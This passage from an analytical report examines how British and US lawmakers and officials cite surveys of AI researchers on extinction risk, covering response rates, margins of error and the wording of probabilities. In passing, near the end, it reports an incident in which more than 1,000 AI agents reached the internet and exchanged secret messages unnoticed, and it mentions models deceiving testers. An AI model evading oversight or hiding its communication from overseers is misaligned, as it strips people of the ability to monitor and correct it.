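St John then said that he saw no existential threat "while the focus is on narrow AI", meaning systems built for particular tasks, and that general AI was still theoretical. This does not contradict the survey, which asked about future advanced systems. Someone who agreed with St John about the AI of 2023 could still have answered 10%.

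St John's statement that general AI "remains a theoretical concept and has not yet been achieved" matches, word for word, part of the briefing that the House of Lords Library (2023) prepared for the debate. The Library had generated that passage with ChatGPT and labelled it as an example of its output. St John also repeated, with almost no changes, the briefing's lines about generative AI adding trillions of dollars to the world economy and about AI's "broadly neutral" effect on employment. He had almost certainly read the briefing, and if so, ChatGPT wrote part of his reply to a survey of AI researchers.

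None of the ten peers who spoke between St John and the minister took up the survey figure.

### What the Lords Library gave members

St John probably had to get the figure from a podcast because the Library's briefing did not include it. The briefing has other figures, including 3,170 AI companies in the UK and £10.6 billion in annual revenue. It mentions existential risk last in a list of 15 dangers taken from an article by the futurist Bernard Marr on the Forbes website, without indicating how many researchers take the danger seriously.

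AI Impacts had published its 2022 results almost a year earlier. The House of Lords Library briefing may have omitted them because its account of calls for regulation concentrated on reports published since the start of 2023. But the briefing also uses a 2021 study by the consultancy PwC on how many jobs AI might automate, so it did not exclude older figures altogether.

Peers use the Library's briefings in debate. Lord Bilimoria listed Marr's dangers in the same order as the briefing. He also quoted PwC's finding that 7% of UK jobs were at high risk, but didn't mention that this applied to the next five years. PwC's estimate rose to just under 30% after 20 years. If the briefing had included a survey figure, a peer would probably have quoted it too, and might well have left out its conditions.

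The House of Lords Library's briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026 deals directly with loss of control over AI. The Library calls its likelihood uncertain and says experts disagree about "when, if ever", AI systems that actively undermine human control will become a significant risk. None of the briefing's 44 notes refers to a survey of AI researchers.

The Library relied on the January 2025 International AI Safety Report and the UK government's annex on future risks for much of this section. Neither gives a percentage for loss of control, so staff who looked there for expert opinion would not have found one to pass on to peers.

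The briefing cites one article from each side of the debate over whether superintelligence threatens human survival. Andrea Miotti called in Time for a global movement to prohibit superintelligent AI, while a 2023 article in the Economist argued that fears of existential risk were "overdone". Two articles can explain the arguments, but citing one from each side gives the impression that the camps are equal, whether or not they are.

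This material mentions other parliaments as regulators and possible partners. The Library's 2023 briefing summarises a European Parliament article on the benefits and risks of AI. In January 2026, Foster urged ministers to study a declaration from a conference in Kuala Lumpur that called on parliaments to set common rules. Neither the summary nor Foster's account includes a figure from a survey of researchers.

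### Estimates from famous individuals

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the debate of 8 January 2026. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at "between 10% and 25%", according to the transcript from Parallel Parliament (2026). Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare the speech but did not say whether the figure came from the group.

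The low end of Amodei's range, 10%, equals the highest median on any of the survey's extinction questions, but Fairfax did not indicate to peers that the range was higher than a typical researcher's estimate. Amodei had given US senators no percentage in 2023.

A much higher figure had come up in the Commons a month earlier, in a debate on AI safety that Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened on 10 December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). According to the fuller transcript from Westminster Brief, he quoted Geoffrey Hinton as saying that the existential risk is "more than 50%".

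American news reports give Hinton's estimate as 10–20%, less than half the figure Mohamed quoted. Mohamed did not say when Hinton had given the higher figure or what period it covered, so MPs could not tell whether he had changed his mind or was answering a different question. A survey median can also change with the wording of the question, but readers can check the wording because it is published.

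Mohamed also quoted warnings from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and described Bengio and Hinton as "godfathers of AI". He did not mention Yann LeCun, who is much more sceptical.

Across the four debates, members used these figures for the risk of catastrophe:

| Date | Speaker | Figure | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2023 | St John | 10% or more | Half of "leading AI researchers" |
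| 24 July 2023 | Fairfax | 5% | Nobody's; a hypothetical |
| 10 December 2025 | Mohamed | More than 50% | Hinton |
| 8 January 2026 | Fairfax | 10–25% | Amodei |
| 29 January 2026 | Strasburger | At least 10% | A majority of researchers in a 2022 survey |
| 29 January 2026 | Strasburger | 5–20% | "Reviews of expert reviews" |
| 29 January 2026 | Markham | "10% or so" | "Very serious and knowledgeable people" |

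In 2023, Fairfax asked peers whether they would board an aeroplane if its engineers said it had a 5% chance of crashing. That figure happens to match the median answer to the survey's general extinction question, but Fairfax called his analogy a "well-known question" and did not attribute the figure to researchers.

Several speakers cited surveys on other subjects. In the Commons debate, Anneliese Dodds cited research in which 72% of the public said they would be more comfortable with AI if it were properly regulated. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, told the Lords on 8 January that six in ten engineering employers already used AI, and that 46% of senior managers did not understand it. These figures support arguments about regulation and skills, but no one in either debate cited a survey of what AI researchers think about extinction.

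### Counting experts without a survey

Members often made claims about how many experts held a view, something a survey can measure. In the July 2023 debate, Clement-Jones noted that more than 1,000 technologists had called for a moratorium in March, and that another 1,000 had said in July that AI was a force for good. He cited this as a sign that the public story about AI "swirls back and forwards".

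The two totals count only the people each campaign persuaded to sign, so their similarity does not show that opinion is evenly split. The letters also made different claims. Someone could believe that AI is a force for good and still want a pause, just as survey respondents could give high probabilities to both very good and very bad outcomes.

Members cited the 2023 extinction statement more than any other evidence of this kind, quoting or paraphrasing it in three of the four debates. On 8 January 2026, Fairfax, Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park and Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick all used it. Goldsmith said that hundreds of experts had signed it "recently", although it was more than two and a half years old by then. In the fourth debate, Foster cited a newer statement, with 800 prominent signatories, that called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

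Sceptics also made unsupported claims about how many experts shared their view. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green peer, said on 8 January that "increasing numbers of experts" believed language models would never reach human-level intelligence without some physical embodiment. She may be right, but only repeated surveys could show that the number was increasing. The AI Impacts surveys did not ask about embodiment, but their forecasts on a related question, when human-level machines will arrive, had moved earlier rather than later.

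Three weeks later, Lord Tarassenko described the range of expert opinion more carefully than most. He placed Hinton at one end, as someone who thinks superintelligence is close, and LeCun at the other, with Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind between them. He suggested that a commission on the ethics of superintelligence might consult all four.

Tarassenko described those who share LeCun's view as "a minority", but it isn't clear that researchers who think superintelligence is a long way off were a minority. In the 2023 survey, the group forecast reached a 50% chance of machines that can do every task only in 2047, and superintelligence is a more demanding standard. Researchers asked in 2026 might well have given earlier dates, after more than two years of rapid progress, but Tarassenko cited no evidence of this.

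Later in the same debate, Lord Patel said that "the timelines are long" and that nobody could be sure when superintelligence would arrive. The next speaker, Clement-Jones, said that many experts thought it could arrive within five to ten years. Both statements can be true, since "many" experts may still be a small share of the field, but peers had no figures to reconcile them.

### How ministers replied

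Viscount Camrose, answering for the government in July 2023, said that some potential risks "may be difficult to quantify and measure", and gave superintelligence endangering humanity as an example. This was the closest any of the four ministers came to discussing a probability, though he did not mention St John's figure in that passage. Three months later, the government cited surveys of the same kind.

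In a December 2025 debate, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, talked about economic growth, chatbots, existing law and the AI Security Institute's testing work, but did not respond to Hinton's "more than 50%" figure. A week later, he said in a written answer that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts", according to the House of Lords Library.

Fairfax asked the government on 8 January to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction. Lord Leong did not do so in his reply, and he did not mention Amodei's estimate. He said that "some experts" thought human-level AI possible by 2030. Leong promised to write to peers whose questions he had been unable to answer, so he may have dealt with the point in a letter.

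Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied to the moratorium debate three weeks later. She did not mention Strasburger's survey or Markham's 10%, or use the word "superintelligence". Part of her answer was nearly identical to Leong's. Both ministers said they could not be sure how AI would affect society over the next five, 10 or 20 years, and called for "evidence-based foresight". The shared wording suggests a prepared departmental line, which would help explain why neither minister addressed the numbers peers had just quoted.

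Other members also left the figures unchallenged. In the Commons, the Conservative front-bench speaker called it naive to expect hostile states to observe international protocols on AI, but he did not question Hinton's estimate. Patel told the Lords on 29 January that he would deliberately take a slightly different view from his colleagues. He had heard Strasburger's figures about 20 minutes earlier, but he argued about moratoriums rather than the figures.

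The rules of debate allowed members to challenge a speaker, and on 8 January Clement-Jones interrupted Leong to ask whether regulating AI at the point of use gave "a free pass" to the developers of general AI. Baroness Kidron then pressed Leong on copyright and on support for British companies. Nobody asked whether the government agreed with Amodei's 10–25% figure, or how many researchers agreed with it.

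## What is lost between the survey and the official record, and does it matter?

British and international documents that cite surveys of AI researchers usually get the number right or nearly right, but they tend to leave out who answered, how many people answered and the exact wording of the question. Some of these omissions hardly matter, but others are serious enough that the same result can sound like a warning in one document and a reassurance in another.

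### Six citations compared

The table shows the results of the citation check for six passages that rely on identifiable surveys. "Kept" means a reader would get the right idea of a detail, "partly" means the wording is vague, incomplete or slightly wrong, and "lost" means the detail is missing or plainly wrong.

| Citation | Form | Respondents | Question | Statistic | Number of answers | Caveats |
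|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK discussion paper, 10% chance by 2035 | Written | Kept | Partly | Kept | Partly | Partly |
| UK discussion paper, "many, if not most" researchers | Written | Partly | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| UK annex, range from 2040 to 2068 | Written | Partly | Partly | Kept | Lost | Partly |
| International report, May 2024 | Written | Partly | Partly | Lost | Lost | Lost |
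| Lord St John, July 2023 | Speech | Partly | Partly | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Lord Strasburger, January 2026 | Speech | Partly | Partly | Kept | Lost | Lost |

The scores involve some judgement. In Hansard (2026), Strasburger cites a survey of "AI researchers", a description that counts as "partly" because AI Impacts invited only authors from two machine learning conferences, but a stricter marker might call it lost. Only the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* describes the respondents precisely, as "published machine learning researchers", and only in one of its two citations.

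Both speakers gave the statistic but left out the number of responses and every caveat. All four passages in the written reports describe the respondents, at least loosely. Only two include any warning about surveys, and the other two give no statistic, only phrases such as "a subset of researchers". The speakers and the reports probably differ because a peer with four minutes to speak quotes a survey for its number, while officials whose draft will go to many reviewers have a reason to avoid numbers that somebody might attack.

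None of the six passages states in the speech or main text how many answers its figure is based on. The discussion paper gives counts for the 2035 figure, but they are in a footnote and some are wrong.

These six examples come from the two UK papers, the international safety reports and four debates in the UK Parliament, all places where expert opinion on advanced AI was likely to come up, so they are not a random sample. A small selection of congressional hearings, statements and speeches contained no survey citations. Searching for surveys by name also finds explicit citations more easily than passing remarks like Lord Markham's "10% or so". The table can show which details disappear, but not how often this happens in official documents generally.

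### The people who did not answer

On paper, leaving out the response rate looks like the most serious omission. Suppose 15% of the people invited to a survey answer it, and half of them give extinction a chance of 5% or more. Those respondents are 7.5% of everyone invited. The true share for the whole group could be anywhere from 7.5%, if all the nonrespondents would have given less than 5%, to 92.5%, if they would all have given 5% or more.

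If r is the response rate and p is the share of respondents who gave a certain answer, the share among everyone invited lies between r × p and r × p + (1 − r). The width of that range, 1 − r, depends only on the response rate, not on the number of respondents. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents as the 2022 one, but its range is slightly wider, at 85 percentage points, because its response rate was lower.

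This test is harsh, since a survey with a 26% response rate, the median in the analysis AI Impacts cites in its defence, would still leave a range of 74 points. Anyone who dismissed the AI Impacts surveys for this reason alone would have to dismiss most other surveys too.

The extremes also assume that all nonrespondents would have answered the same way. Less drastic assumptions give a much narrower range. In 2023, 58% of respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome at 5% or more, and the table shows how that share would change under different assumptions about the nonrespondents.

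| How the people who did not answer would have replied | Share of everyone invited giving 5% or more |
|---|---|
| All below 5% | 9% |
| One in five gives 5% or more | 26% |
| Like respondents with at least 20 years in their field | 49% |
| One in ten dismisses the risk; the rest are like respondents | 53% |
| Exactly like respondents | 58% |
| All 5% or more | 94% |

To choose between these rows, researchers need to know something about the people who did not answer. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The biggest difference was that people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66% as common, and people in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee.

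Underrepresenting a group biases the result only if that group holds different views. Industry and academic respondents had the same median for extinction, 5%, so the shortage of industry researchers probably had little effect. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Even if they were 20 percentage points less likely than men to answer 5% or more, raising their share of respondents to match their share of invitations would lower the overall proportion giving that answer by less than one point. The shortage of people in Asia probably makes the survey understate concern, if anything. Respondents who took their first degree there had a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America.

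Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect on these answers, which is fair as a description of the effect's size. But the share of respondents who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance falls steadily with time in the field, from 54% of those with five or more years to 51% with ten or more and 48% with twenty or more. These groups overlap, so the gap between newcomers and veterans must be wider than these figures show. If everyone who didn't answer thought like the veterans, the share for the whole group would be 49% and the median would fall just below 5%, which is hardly a different finding.

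Public records cannot show who skipped the survey because they find the subject ridiculous. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents skipped it because of their opinions, and considers even that figure unlikely. If all of them dismissed the risk, the 58% would fall to 53%, as the table shows.

Enthusiasts could not have produced the result either. Even if all of the 10.3% of respondents who had thought "a great deal" about the subject gave 5% or more, 53% of the others must have done so too.

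This evidence makes the true share much more likely to be around half than near 9% or 94%, though it doesn't prove that the non-respondents were typical. A peer who leaves out the response rate therefore hides a real weakness, but one that probably wouldn't reverse the result. Giving the rate alone, as the UK discussion paper's footnote does for the 2022 survey, could mislead in the other direction by suggesting that answers from 17% of a profession are no guide to the views of the rest.

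### How precise is "half"?

The number of answers also matters because, even if respondents perfectly represented everyone invited, chance would affect who received each question. For a share p based on n answers, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The margin is widest when p is one half, as it is in the most quoted result.

| Question on extinction or severe disempowerment | Year | Answers | Margin around 50% |
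|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | ±8.0 points |
| Human inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | ±7.7 points |
| Human inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | ±3.8 points |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | ±2.7 points |

Giving the size of the whole survey can still mislead listeners about the margin of error for a single question. Someone who heard that 738 people took part in 2022 would reasonably assume a margin of under four points, but the margin for the question about loss of control was about twice that.

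With 162 answers, "half" could mean from 42% to 58% of the researchers who might have received the question. That makes little difference to St John's point, since 42% would still be a lot of researchers. It matters more for Strasburger's word "majority", since the survey could not show that most of the wider group agreed with the people who answered.

The larger 2023 survey did not settle the matter. Of the 661 people who answered the question, 51% gave a figure of 10% or more. If four to ten of them had written 5% instead of 10%, the median would have dropped below 10% (the exact number is unknown because the published 51% is rounded). An official who then wrote that "researchers' estimate fell from 10% to 5%" would be reporting a change in the answers of at most ten people.

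Chance would almost never produce some of the changes between surveys, such as the fall from 48% to 38% in the share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 10%. The two surveys did not invite the same people, however. Quoting only the median, which did not change, hides this fall, and quoting the 2022 survey in 2026 gives the more alarming of the two results.

### Three claims about eleven answers

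"The median answer was 10%", "a majority said at least 10%" and "experts put the chance at 10%" mean different things, though politicians and journalists often treat them as the same statement. Three invented panels of eleven experts illustrate the differences. The answers are percentages, listed from lowest to highest.

| Panel | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more | Gave exactly 10% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
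| A | 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 10, 20, 50, 90 | 10% | 6 of 11 | 3 of 11 | 18% |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 40% | 6 of 11 | None | 36% |
| C | 10 from all eleven | 10% | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 10% |

"A majority said at least 10%" is true of all three panels, including B, where the typical expert's estimate is much higher. "The median answer was 10%" is true of A and C but doesn't show how much the experts disagree. "Experts put the chance at 10%" is accurate only for panel C, where they agree. In panel A, three experts chose 10%, five chose a lower figure and three chose a higher one.

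The real answers look much more like panel A than panel C. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some chance to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes, and their estimates ranged from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism. St John and Strasburger both used the "majority" form, from which listeners could at least tell that a minority disagreed. The UK discussion paper used "the median respondent", which is accurate but unclear to readers who don't remember what a median is.

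Newspapers and websites have gone further. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, presents a median as a shared estimate. The article then attributes to the survey a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but 5% was the median for the questions about AI advances in general. The median for the question about losing control was 10%.

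The choice between a median and a mean also matters. Panel A's mean is 18%, well above its median, largely because of one answer of 90%. For "extremely bad" outcomes in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 9%. An official who quotes "2047" and "5%" together is combining an averaged date with a median risk. Very confident respondents can shift the averaged date a long way but hardly affect the median.

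### What would happen, and by when

St John spoke only of humans going extinct. The survey's question also covered severe disempowerment, which would include a future in which billions of people live but have no say in what happens to them. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance and disempowerment a 9% chance would answer 10%, and so would someone who gives extinction 10% and disempowerment 0%. Each answer is therefore an upper limit on that person's estimate for extinction alone, and the survey cannot show how far below it the estimate lies.

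The Forecasting Research Institute did ask about extinction alone in its 2022 poll, and the AI experts gave a median of 3% by 2100. That is lower than 5%, as expected for a narrower question with a deadline. But Grace and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 10% for the 3% median, so the two results may not really differ.

How much this omission matters for policy is debatable, since permanent disempowerment might justify the same precautions as extinction. But peers who heard St John would have thought only of extinction.

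Like Strasburger, the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) substitutes "superintelligence" for the survey's own terms. The survey's respondents distinguished between human-level AI and superintelligence. Their median estimates were a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of reaching human level, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

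The effect of omitting a deadline is easier to judge, because the 2023 survey asked about extinction or disempowerment both with and without one. The share of respondents who put the probability at 10% or more was 47% without a deadline and 41% with a limit of 100 years. The gap is probably not due to chance, but it is small, which suggests that these researchers think most of the danger lies within the next century.

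If a 5% risk of catastrophe were spread evenly over a century, the chance would be about 0.5% in the first ten years and 1.5% in the first thirty. The real risk is unlikely to be even, since it depends on when very capable AI arrives. A minister who hears "5%" in a debate about what to do this year could easily take it as the risk over the next decade. That would be ten times too high if the risk were spread evenly, but it could be right if the respondents expected the danger to come early. The survey results don't show when they expected it.

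### From percentages to words

Many official documents avoid these problems by giving no percentage, but describing probability in words has problems too. The UK government's annex on future risks ends with a "probability yardstick" from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which matches phrases to ranges of probability. Several survey estimates of the chance of catastrophe fall within its two lowest ranges.

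| Phrase on the yardstick | Probability | Survey results for catastrophe in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Median of 2% (Zhang and colleagues); medians of 5% (AI Impacts) |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Median of 10% for loss of control (AI Impacts); mean of 18% (Müller and Bostrom) |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | None |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | None |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | None |
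| Highly likely | 80–90% | None |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | None |

The phrases are too coarse for this subject. Zhang and colleagues' 2% and the later 5% are both a "remote chance", although the second is two and a half times the first. An estimate of 7% has no phrase because it falls in a gap between the yardstick's bands. The few respondents who could have moved the 2023 median for loss of control from 10% to 5% would also have changed its phrase from "highly unlikely" to "remote chance".

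The annex's executive summary reports that many experts see an existential threat from AI as "highly unlikely", which means 10–20% on the yardstick. The phrase is evidently meant to describe the sceptics, but at 10–20% they would be at least as worried as the median respondent on any of the AI Impacts extinction questions, and would agree with Geoffrey Hinton's widely reported estimate. GO-Science probably did not mean this. Later in the annex, it describes the same view as "very low likelihood", a phrase that is not on the yardstick, and it prints the yardstick without explaining where in the text it applies.

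The companion discussion paper's phrase for loss of control, "a real possibility", has the opposite problem. A reader who checked the annex would find "realistic possibility" defined as a 40–50% chance, several times higher than the survey medians.

With this much freedom, a writer can make the same survey sound frightening or comforting without stating anything false. All of these descriptions fit the 2023 results:

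| Subject | Alarming version | Reassuring version |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome from human-level AI | 58% of researchers gave it at least a 5% chance | 62% gave it less than a 10% chance |
| Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control | 51% gave it at least a 10% chance | 49% gave it less than a 10% chance |
| Median of 5% | One chance in twenty | A remote chance |
| Overall outlook | Nearly half of the optimists still gave "extremely bad" at least 5% | 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad |

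The Washington Examiner ran an alarming headline about the survey, while Scientific American covered it under a headline about exaggerated risks. Of the 671 people asked, 55% thought public concern about future AI risks was due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A sceptical minister could also have cited this result, but none of the six citations in the first table mentions it.

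Psychologists and intelligence analysts have long known that readers disagree on what phrases like "serious possibility" mean. In his essay *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled an official estimate from 1951 that used those words to describe the chance of an attack on Yugoslavia. Kent had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

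A published scale does not fully solve this. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) asked volunteers what probabilities they took sentences from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports to convey. The panel has a scale much like the yardstick. Even when readers had the scale in front of them, their numbers were closer to 50 percent than the official ranges, so they took "very unlikely" to mean something more probable than the scientists intended. If people read the annex the same way, "highly unlikely" may reassure them less than its writers expected.

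The volunteers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the phrase in the sentence. Government papers could easily do this, and it would help the writers as well as the readers. If GO-Science had needed to write "highly unlikely (10–20%)", somebody would probably have asked whether the sceptics really thought the risk was that high.

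## How much of the policy argument depends on the figures?

Most of the policy arguments that cite surveys of AI researchers would hold without them. The UK government would still have a case for more research, and most of the peers who want a moratorium on superintelligence would still have their main reasons. In the US Congress, sponsors of recent bills rely entirely on other evidence. The figures matter most for expensive policies, since the case for them can depend heavily on whether the risk of catastrophe is 1% or 10%.

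### The removal test

The removal test checks how much a survey figure contributes to an argument by taking the figure out and seeing whether the conclusion still follows from what is left. The conclusion may stand unchanged, have weaker support, or no longer follow.

Suppose a minister wants to fund safety research because AI models have deceived their testers, and mentions in passing that the median researcher puts the risk of extinction at 5%. Without the survey, the test results would still support the minister's conclusion. If the minister had also argued that researchers widely share the worry, losing the survey would weaken the case. If the minister had argued only that most researchers see a real risk and the government should follow their judgement, losing the survey would leave the conclusion unsupported.

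The test covers an argument's logic but not its effect on an audience. A number can get a subject onto the agenda even if nobody's reasoning depends on it. The test can also mislead when either of two supports would be enough for the argument, because removing them one at a time makes both look unnecessary. Removing them together as well would show whether the argument needs at least one of them.

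### The UK discussion paper

The main conclusion of the UK government's 2023 discussion paper does not depend on the surveys. The government concludes, "Regardless of likelihood, these risks require further research", because the risks can amplify one another and cause significant harm. Many of them, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and biased algorithms, have little to do with when human-level AI arrives.

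Taken literally, "regardless of likelihood" is too strong, since a risk with no chance of happening needs no research. The officials may have meant that nobody knows the likelihood and that research is needed to estimate it. In that case, the wide disagreement among survey respondents would have supported their argument better than the figure they quoted, a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035.

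The paper's claim that highly capable AI agents could arrive "in the not too distant future" depends more on that figure. Officials also cite the ambitions of AI companies, and forecasts based on computing costs and the growth of research, which "sometimes" give more than a 10% chance by 2035. The claim would still have support without the surveys, but less of it.

The second forecast depends partly on the surveys. Its only reference is a 2021 essay by Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, which funded AI Impacts. Karnofsky summarises forecasts by his colleagues alongside the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Without the surveys and the essay, the main remaining support is the companies' aims and beliefs, which are poor evidence of a date but may be enough to support a claim about what "could" happen.

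One claim in the paper does depend on survey figures. Officials write that "many, if not most, other researchers" do not expect human-level AI within twenty years and are not concerned about it. The survey cited in the footnote supports only part of this claim, and the only other source is an opinion piece by one sceptic. A government needs survey data to say what most researchers think, though not to recommend research.

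### The case for a moratorium

Lord Strasburger relied on numbers more than anyone else in the Lords debate of January 2026. According to Parallel Parliament, he quoted the 2022 survey and then said that even a 1% risk "would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry". He called a moratorium with binding regulation "our only hope". He had in effect set a threshold of 1%, so he needed a reason to think the risk was higher.

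Without the survey, he would still have had the 5–20% range that he attributed to unnamed reviews. Without either, he would have had only a list of dangers and warnings from company leaders and academics, to which he attached no probabilities. These are reasons for concern, but they don't show that the risk exceeds 1%, and his comparison with aviation would no longer support a moratorium.

The comparison with aviation is weak. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so a 1% risk per flight would mean about 1,000 crashes daily. The survey asked about a single catastrophe over an unlimited period. People may be right to find a 1% chance of that intolerable too, but aviation standards don't show that they are.

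Lord Hunt of Kings Heath and the Bishop of Hereford made arguments that did not depend on the surveys. Hunt, who opened the debate, gave no probability. He cited a warning from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute's worst-case scenario of irreversible loss of control, and Demis Hassabis's statement that he would back a pause if others joined. Hunt then pointed to arms treaties that countries had agreed in equally difficult times. The Bishop argued for a moratorium on moral grounds, saying that intelligence without wisdom or love can lead to very bad actions.

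The opponents' arguments would not change either. Baroness Neville-Jones agreed that the danger was real but thought a moratorium impossible in the short term, with Donald Trump in the White House. Lord Tarassenko thought it unenforceable. Lord Markham accepted a risk of about 10% but still opposed a one-sided moratorium because he feared hostile rivals more. These peers disagreed with Hunt about whether governments would obey a treaty and what would happen if some didn't, and a survey of machine learning researchers provides little evidence on either question.

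### Testimony and bills in Congress

In the congressional records examined here, the strongest citation of a survey comes from a sceptic, Omaar. Her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* refers to a "2020 survey on existential risk scenarios", which her endnote attributes to Sam Clarke and colleagues. Clarke's team asked 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations which kinds of AI catastrophe were most likely, and 75 replied, but the team did not ask how likely a catastrophe was.

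Omaar quotes the pollsters' remark that it was "no longer clear which AI risk scenarios experts find most plausible", but none of their results. The remark supports her view that governments should first better understand how AI might cause an existential disaster. That view would be only somewhat weaker without it, because she also argues that experts contradict one another about AGI and that policymakers can't know who is right. Her main proposal would be just as sensible without the poll. It is an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would develop tests for AGI and plan a response in case someone builds it.

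Bills show more clearly what legislators regard as evidence, because many begin with findings that explain why Congress should act. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) lists ten warnings about AI, six of them about the automation of work. The only probability of catastrophe in the findings is Geoffrey Hinton's "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will "wipe us out", and no finding quotes a survey of researchers.

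Deleting Hinton's estimate would barely affect the bill. The moratorium on new data centers would last until Congress had passed laws on the safety of AI products, job losses, electricity bills, pollution and union labor, among other things. Someone who thought extinction impossible could support most of those laws.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, announces a far more drastic measure but gives no probability. It relies on recent incidents, including one in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. It also quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards proved inadequate, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. Axios noted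 that the bill's full text was not yet public, so it may contain other evidence.

Representative Brad Sherman of California has made a much cheaper proposal. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from his office, describes research grants and a program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to detect and prevent AI systems that form their own goals.

| Bill | Main measure | Evidence its sponsors cite | Probability of catastrophe |
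|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Moratorium Act | No new AI data centers until Congress passes new laws | Remarks by executives and scientists; open letters | Hinton's 10–20% |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban on superintelligence; temporary pause on advanced AI | Recent incidents; companies' own promises | None in the announcement |
| AI Research and Threat Assessment Act | Federal research into AI systems with their own goals | Test results; predictions by Sam Altman and others; a book title | None on the bill's web page |

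The book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, co-written by Nate Soares, who advised on Sherman's bill. The book's title is a much stronger claim than any survey median would support, but Sherman wants only "a few million" dollars, which he could defend with a far lower estimate of the risk.

### What legislators use instead of surveys

The 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority has stayed in political use much longer than any survey result. Committee staff at the California State Assembly quoted it in a bill analysis and named three AI companies whose chief executives had signed. Representative Ted Lieu, who also signed it, was still worried about existential risk a year later, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). He and a colleague had sought a rule that a human must take part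 in any decision to launch nuclear weapons.

The statement is weaker evidence of expert opinion than a survey because it leaves out everyone who declined to sign. Most of the people invited to take the AI Impacts surveys did not respond either, but the surveys at least recorded how many, and they included answers from researchers who saw no danger. The statement does provide more accountability, since each signatory publicly endorsed a position and can be questioned about it.

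Quoting a named scientist can give legislators the reasoning behind a view, which a survey median leaves out. In his Senate statement, Bourgon quoted Hinton's remark that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. A senator can look for counterexamples to that argument. But legislators can also choose which scientist to rely on. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, told the Senate forums about "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" (Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*). Only some kind of count would show whether Hinton or Ng had more colleagues on his side.

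Company leaders have a commercial stake but also know things outsiders don't, including how their unreleased models behave. An executive who says the company's own product might kill everyone appears to be speaking against self-interest, which usually makes a witness more believable. But such a warning can also make the product sound powerful, and a broadcast on the public television station TPT noted long-standing scepticism about the motives of executives and researchers who raise these alarms.

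The leaders' estimates can support a policy argument even if they are inaccurate. Stuart Russell defended a 2025 statement against superintelligence as a modest request for safeguards, since the companies building the technology themselves say there is a significant chance it will wipe out humanity. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* quotes his comment. He treats the estimate as an admission. If a company believes its product could kill everyone, it ought to show that the product is safe before going further, even if its estimate is far too high. A survey of conference authors couldn't support the same argument, because most of them aren't building the product.

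Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, similarly relies on executives, quoting Altman's description of the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us". He argues that the government should not approve uncontrollable AI until it is "absolutely certain" of keeping it in check. Any risk above zero fails that standard, so a survey result of 1% would support his argument as well as one of 10%.

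Chuck Schumer tried to collect estimates himself at the December 2023 forum on doomsday scenarios. In his prepared remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he recalled the open letter that had called for a six-month pause. He then asked everyone in the room for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI turns out disastrously, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). Participants gave answers "all over the place" or declined to answer, and one called the experience "kind of surreal".

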